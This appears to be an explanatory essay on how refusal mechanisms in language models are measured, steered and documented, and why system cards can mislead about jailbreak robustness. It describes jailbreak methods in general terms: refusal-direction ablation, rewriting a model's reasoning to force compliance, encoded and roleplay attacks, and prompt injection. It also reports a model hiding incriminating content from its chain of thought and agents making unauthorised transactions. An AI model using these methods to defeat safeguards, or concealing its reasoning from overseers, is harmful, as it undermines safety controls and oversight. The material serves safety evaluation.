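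Testing a probe on attack types left out of its training data shows whether it has learned something general or only recognises the wrappers it was trained on. The threshold should stay fixed during this test, because a probe can still rank prompts correctly when all its scores have fallen below the threshold. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* adds a test with two collections of harmless prompts. A harm probe should be unable to tell them apart, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 means it is responding to where the prompts came from.

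Agreement between independent tools is hard to obtain because two probes trained on the same prompts can share the same mistake, and a sparse autoencoder and a probe may both depend on activations at the same token. Combining a direction from one set of prompts, a probe trained on another, and a patching experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could also ask the model whether the request is harmful, as Zhao and colleagues did. In the invented example, a second probe trained on harmful requests with varied wording would probably rely little on $b$. It would read about 2 under the attack that weakens the refusal computation and about 10 under the attack that only changes the wording.

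## Why can a model's documentation differ from its behaviour under attack?

A model's documentation describes one version of the model under the conditions its developer tested. An attacker can choose other conditions, and the developer may later retrain the model or change its instructions or external filters. An accurate account of how a model refuses plain requests can therefore be a poor guide to what it does during a jailbreak.

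### What developers publish

Most people who judge a commercial model can't run experiments on its activations, so they rely on its system card, a document in which the developer reports safety tests and describes safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two kinds of jailbreak test. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, written by attacker models. To test whether the model resists unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of these prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. In the second, attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its answers.

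Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both. The comparison on the fixed prompts is uneven, though, because the attackers were instructed to jailbreak those earlier models, so OpenAI expects the older models to score lower. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Both this finding and OpenAI's refusal rates concern behaviour. Neither the robustness section of the Astra card nor Anthropic's summary of its jailbreak findings traces refusals to directions, attention heads or features. OpenAI has added classifiers that read internal activations to detect cyber abuse of GPT-5.6, but such a classifier can catch a harmful request without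 explaining why the model refuses or complies.

The law doesn't require such an explanation either. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category aimed at the most capable models, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply. The code calls for safety measures that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks. Its Model Documentation Form covers topics such as architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. A developer could meet these duties with good behavioural tests, without explaining which internal components produce refusals.

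Published accounts of refusal mechanisms come mostly from research on open models. Anyone who applies them to a commercial product has to assume that they also hold for a different model with its own training and safeguards.

### How training changes the refusal direction

Models that start out identical can learn to refuse in different ways. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using three methods separately on each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning (Ra-SFT) does the same, but precedes each answer with written reasoning about whether the request is safe. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to prefer the better of two answers.

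The researchers tested the resulting models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT prompts consist of plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The researchers also counted how many of 250 harmless questions from XSTest the models refused.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless questions refused |
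|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ra-SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ra-SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
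| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Ra-SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success in all six comparisons, although Ra-SFT is described in the appendix as having the strongest reduction. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the methods used different data. SFT and Ra-SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO, which needs paired answers, used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from the same safety collection. This may explain some of ORPO's advantage and some of the differences inside the models.

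The researchers extracted the refusal direction from each model with 256 pairs of plain harmful and harmless prompts, much as Arditi and colleagues had done. All three methods produced directions that differed from the base model's and from one another. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction.

How far the three directions diverged depended on the layer and the model. In Gemma, they moved closer together in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged again in the middle layers. The directions converged least in Llama.

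Resampling the prompts gave nearly the same direction each time, with similarities above 0.9 except in the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, where they were between 0.7 and 0.8. The choice of prompts therefore probably doesn't explain the differences in Gemma. The researchers kept the random seed fixed, so they didn't measure how much a direction varies by chance when the same training method is repeated with a different seed.

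They also measured where the direction is strongest. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so they divided the length of the direction $r^{(l)}$ by the average length of the activations at that layer:

$$m^{(l)} = \frac{\|r^{(l)}\|}{\mu^{(l)}}, \qquad \mu^{(l)} = \frac{1}{2N}\Big(\sum_{i\in H}\|h_i^{(l)}\| + \sum_{i\in S}\|h_i^{(l)}\|\Big).$$

Here $H$ and $S$ are the $N$ harmful and $N$ harmless prompts. With SFT and ORPO, this value peaked in layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and in layers 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. With Ra-SFT it rose gradually through the network in both models. Gemma trained with ORPO was an exception and had its highest values in the late layers.

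### Which components do the work

The components behind refusal changed with training too. The researchers replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one, first in whole layers and then in single attention heads and MLPs within the five most important layers. On their scale, an effect of 1 means the replacement fully removes the model's preference for refusing. A negative effect means the component normally works against refusal.

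Late layers had the strongest effects with all three training methods. In Llama, the leading component with SFT was head 25 in layer 30, which worked against refusal with an effect of -0.33. With Ra-SFT it was the MLP in layer 31, with an effect of 0.90, and with ORPO the effects were spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma, effects were fairly even across components with SFT and ORPO, from 0.24 to 0.47, but Ra-SFT produced an uneven circuit in which the MLP in layer 39 worked against refusal (-0.44). In Qwen, MLP layers dominated under all three methods.

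A list of important components for one of these models would therefore be partly wrong for another model trained from the same base. Some lists also changed within a single model when the researchers resampled the prompt pairs. The new rankings correlated with the original at 0.93 for Gemma with Ra-SFT, but only 0.45 with SFT and 0.39 with ORPO. Many components in the SFT and ORPO models had similar effects, so small changes in the data reordered them.

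### How well steering works after each kind of training

To test whether developers could use a documented refusal direction to repair a model, the researchers added the direction to the activations while the models answered 250 WildJailbreak prompts. They tried the five layers where the direction is largest, which they call recognition layers, and the five where patching had the most effect, which they call execution layers. These names reflect a theory about what the layers do, which the experiment doesn't establish.

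The table gives attack success, and accuracy on 200 questions from the MMLU knowledge test, without steering and at the highest steering strength.

| Model and training | Attack success, recognition layers | MMLU, recognition layers | Attack success, execution layers | MMLU, execution layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% to 35.2% | 52.5% to 53.0% | 43.2% to 39.6% | 53.5% to 55.5% |
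| Gemma, Ra-SFT | 36.0% to 17.2% | 43.0% to 42.5% | 38.0% to 32.8% | 41.0% to 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% to 5.6% | 59.0% to 30.0% | 31.2% to 20.4% | 58.5% to 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% to 7.6% | 49.5% to 34.0% | 18.8% to 8.4% | 57.0% to 56.5% |

Steering worked best in Gemma with Ra-SFT, where it halved attack success without reducing accuracy. In Qwen with Ra-SFT, where the two sets of layers coincide, attack success fell only from 32.4% to 30.8%. In Gemma with ORPO, it was already 3.2% and fell to 2.8%. Even at half the highest strength, steering cut Llama's accuracy from 35.5% to zero with SFT, from 28.5% to zero with ORPO, and from 31.5% to 4.0% with Ra-SFT.

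The study concludes that steering the recognition layers is consistently more effective. Qwen with ORPO is an exception. Steering its recognition layers lowered attack success by 8.8 points, while steering its execution layers lowered it by 10.4, and only steering the execution layers left accuracy intact. All the figures come from single runs. Even with the steering strength set to zero, the same model's attack success differed by up to 2.4 points between the two set-ups, so small differences are weak evidence.

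Pushing one attention head worked less well than pushing whole layers. It had little effect on Gemma, and Llama with SFT began repeating the word "I", which a phrase-matching score could miscount as a refusal.

The researchers never measured the refusal direction on jailbreak prompts, so their results can't show how an attack acts on each circuit. They suggest that Llama and Gemma with SFT are vulnerable to roleplay and similar reframing because their refusals depend on attention heads that are sensitive to wording. They think Qwen is vulnerable to encoded requests because its refusals depend on MLP layers. But the base version of Qwen complied with over 70% of encoded requests before it was trained to refuse, so the weakness may have little to do with the refusal circuit. Their explanation also fits Gemma with SFT poorly, because they describe that circuit as evenly spread over components.

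### Averages and the worst case

The same results show that a single safety figure can be misleading. Llama with Ra-SFT complied with 6.7% of StrongREJECT prompts but 45.3% of WildJailbreak prompts, so someone who saw only the first figure would badly underestimate the risk from the second set.

An average over several kinds of attack can hide one that works. Qwen with ORPO complied with 3.8% of the StrongREJECT prompts, or 16 of 420. When the attack removed the vowels from the request, the model complied with 18.3%, or 11 of 60. More than two thirds of its failures therefore came from one of the seven kinds of prompt. With only 60 prompts of each kind, the exact rate is uncertain, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

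Repeated attempts matter as well. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that the model withstands all $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that resists 99% of single attempts would withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time. OpenAI accounts for this in Astra's conversational jailbreak test, where the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one.

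The Astra card gives both types of figure for prompt injection, where an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect attacks on average. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems with adversarial attacks, allowed 15 attempts per scenario on a separate benchmark and estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so repetition explains only part of the gap. Still, a reader who saw only the first figure would think Astra much more resistant than a reader who saw both.

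### Instructions, settings and versions

Documentation has to state the instructions a model received during testing, because a system prompt can hold back harmful answers even without the refusal direction, as it did in Llama-2. Instructions can also change newer models' measured safety on tasks that aren't jailbreaks. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with and without a policy on when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of cases without the policy and 7.4% with it, while Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%.

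The same model may also answer a request from one user and refuse it from another. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more readily for accounts flagged as potentially high risk. A refusal mechanism measured on ordinary accounts might have a different threshold on flagged ones, or refusals for flagged accounts might depend on other components of the model.

Some documentation covers a setting that the developer didn't fully test. GPT-5.5 Pro runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with extra computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treated the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for Pro, and tested Pro separately where it thought the difference could matter. That may be reasonable for refusal rates, but it leaves open whether the extra computation changes the outcome of an attack.

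Developers can also update a model without changing its name. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. If training shifts the refusal direction as much as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found, a circuit documented for one version needs checking again after each update. Even the same version can respond differently to the same prompt. In two runs of a Gemma model trained with ORPO, on the same hardware and software, responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

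### Reasoning before the answer

Most evidence on refusal directions comes from models that answer immediately. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, which becomes part of the input for their answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the chain of thought affects refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model.

They computed the refusal direction from 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, using activations either at the end of the user's instruction or at the marker that ends the reasoning. They then subtracted the direction from one layer at a time while the model handled 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which it normally refuses. In different runs, they kept the reasoning the model had written without steering, removed it, or let the model write new reasoning during steering. The table gives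 the best result across the layers they tried.

| Steering away from refusal | Reasoning the model reads | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Original | 39% |
| Direction from the end of the reasoning | Original | 43% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | None | 70% |
| Direction from the end of the instruction | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
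| None | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Steering failed on more than half of the requests when the original reasoning was kept. The answer still depended on the case for refusing that the model had made there. When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, it complied almost every time. In the last row, the activations were not steered, and the rewritten text alone made the model comply with 48 of the 100 requests.

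Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the written reasoning and the activations that Arditi and colleagues' method captures. If a document reported only one of the two figures, readers could conclude that the model resists such interventions (from the 39%) or that the direction controls refusal by itself (from the 94%).

Yang and colleagues infer that the original reasoning actively rebuilds the refusal signal, because removing the reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70%. But they don't report a run with neither reasoning nor steering. A model that always reasons might comply with some harmful requests just because the reasoning is missing, and that would account for part of the increase. They also suggest suppressing the reasoning as a possible defence, which is hard to reconcile with the higher compliance they found without it.

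Scoring adds some uncertainty. On 50 human-labelled answers, searching for stock refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, so Yang and colleagues used a safety classifier, which was right 86% of the time. Scoring errors could explain a difference as small as 39% against 43%, but not the gap between 48% and 94%.

The study used one model and no jailbreaks. Its last row points to a possible attack, because anyone able to replace a model's reasoning could influence the answer without access to its activations. This resembles a prefill attack, except that the planted text comes before the answer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic prevents developers who created their accounts on or after 31 August 2026 from altering Claude's earlier context. The company's stated aim is to make the model harder to copy,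 but the restriction might also block this attack. If so, whether the attack is possible could depend on when the account was created.

An ordinary jailbreak can also succeed through the model's own reasoning. In one example from *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Llama with Ra-SFT received a disguised request for political misinformation. It reasoned that creative and persuasive writing isn't harmful, labelled the request safe and complied. The refusal signal may well have been weak by the time the answer began, which would fit the refusal-direction explanation. But the error arose in the reasoning, so a measurement at the last prompt token would be too early to detect it.

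A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, isn't a complete record of its computation, and it may be getting less informative. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Reading the chain of thought can therefore supplement measurements of the model's activations but can't replace them.

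### Filters outside the model

In a commercial product, classifiers separate from the model may block a request before the model answers or stop the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos answers, the cause may be these safeguards rather than the refusal circuit the two share.

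Help Net Security reports that Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity tasks from Claude Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A refusal that a user attributes to Opus 5.5 could therefore have come from Opus 4.8 or from a filter, and an explanation of refusal in Opus 5.5 would not apply to either.

These layers can make a product safer than its model. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also found no critical-severity jailbreak of its cybersecurity safeguards, which include classifiers with a temporarily wider safety margin. These results are compatible because they describe different systems. OpenAI likewise ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the production safeguards, which it expects to make harmful help much harder to obtain.

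The reverse mistake is more dangerous. If a developer documents low attack success for a product with filters, a customer may assume that the model would refuse the same attacks without the filters. That would be wrong wherever the model runs without them or an attacker has found a way past them.

### How much is a documented mechanism worth?

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for publishing mechanisms found on plain requests. Such a mechanism can lead to defences, such as Yu and colleagues' ReFAT training, that work against attacks it wasn't derived from. In Gemma with Ra-SFT, adding a direction computed from plain prompts halved the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks. Documenting a direction also gives other researchers a prediction to test, which reporting only a refusal rate does not.

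A causal explanation can sound more general than it is. A reader who learns that removing one direction disables refusal may conclude that the developer understands refusal and can detect when it fails. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* warns against treating current training methods as a reliable defence, but it also overstates what circuits can do. It claims that circuits predict weaknesses that standard behavioural tests can't detect, although the weaknesses it describes were found in behavioural tests and only afterwards explained using circuits.

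Behavioural results can create false confidence too. OpenAI updated the Astra card six days after publication to caution that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. But a reader can see which attacks a behavioural test included, and can't tell from a circuit diagram whether anyone has tested the circuit under attack.

On balance, a mechanism found on plain requests is worth publishing as a hypothesis about what to test and how a repair might work. It shouldn't count as evidence that a model is safe against jailbreaks until someone has tested the mechanism under attack, and the safety claim should then depend on the results, including the worst ones.

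### A model entry that claims only what was tested

The entry below shows how a developer could document a refusal mechanism within these limits. The model and all the numbers are invented. The developer made four suffix attempts and four roleplay attempts on each of 100 harmful requests.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Example-8B-Instruct, version 1.2, weights of 3 March 2026 |
| System prompt | Developer's default, printed in full with the entry |
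| Reasoning mode | Off |
| External filters | None |
| Mechanism | Refusal direction at layer 14, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless plain requests |
| Attack kinds | Adversarial suffixes and roleplay attacks; no prefill, persuasive or encoded attacks |
| Successful attacks studied | 120 of 400 suffix attempts; 200 of 400 roleplay attempts |
| Worst case | 88 of 100 requests answered at least once in eight attempts |
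| Test 1: signal is weak when the model complies and strong when it refuses | Passed for suffixes; failed for roleplay, where the signal fell equally in successful and failed attacks |
| Test 2: restoring the signal brings back refusal | Passed for suffixes (96 of 120); failed for roleplay (70 of 200) |
| Test 3: the circuit alone reproduces the model's output under attack | Not tested |
| Test 4: the signal predicts which new attacks succeed | Weak pass for suffixes (78% correct, 70% by always guessing refusal); failed for roleplay (51% correct, 50% by guessing) |
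| Claim | In this version and setting, a weaker refusal signal accounts for most of the successful suffix attacks studied. It does not account for most of the roleplay attacks. |

The average success rate in this example is 40%, but an attacker with eight attempts gets an answer to 88% of the requests. Reporting both figures keeps readers from mistaking the average for the worst case. The entry should also include the roleplay failures because they show where the explanation stops applying.

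The entry would need new tests after any further training, since training could change both the direction and the components that write it. The model with reasoning turned on would need a separate entry, with measurements taken before and during the reasoning. If the developer added a filter, the results for the mechanism would still apply to the model, but the worst case for users of the product would have to be measured again.
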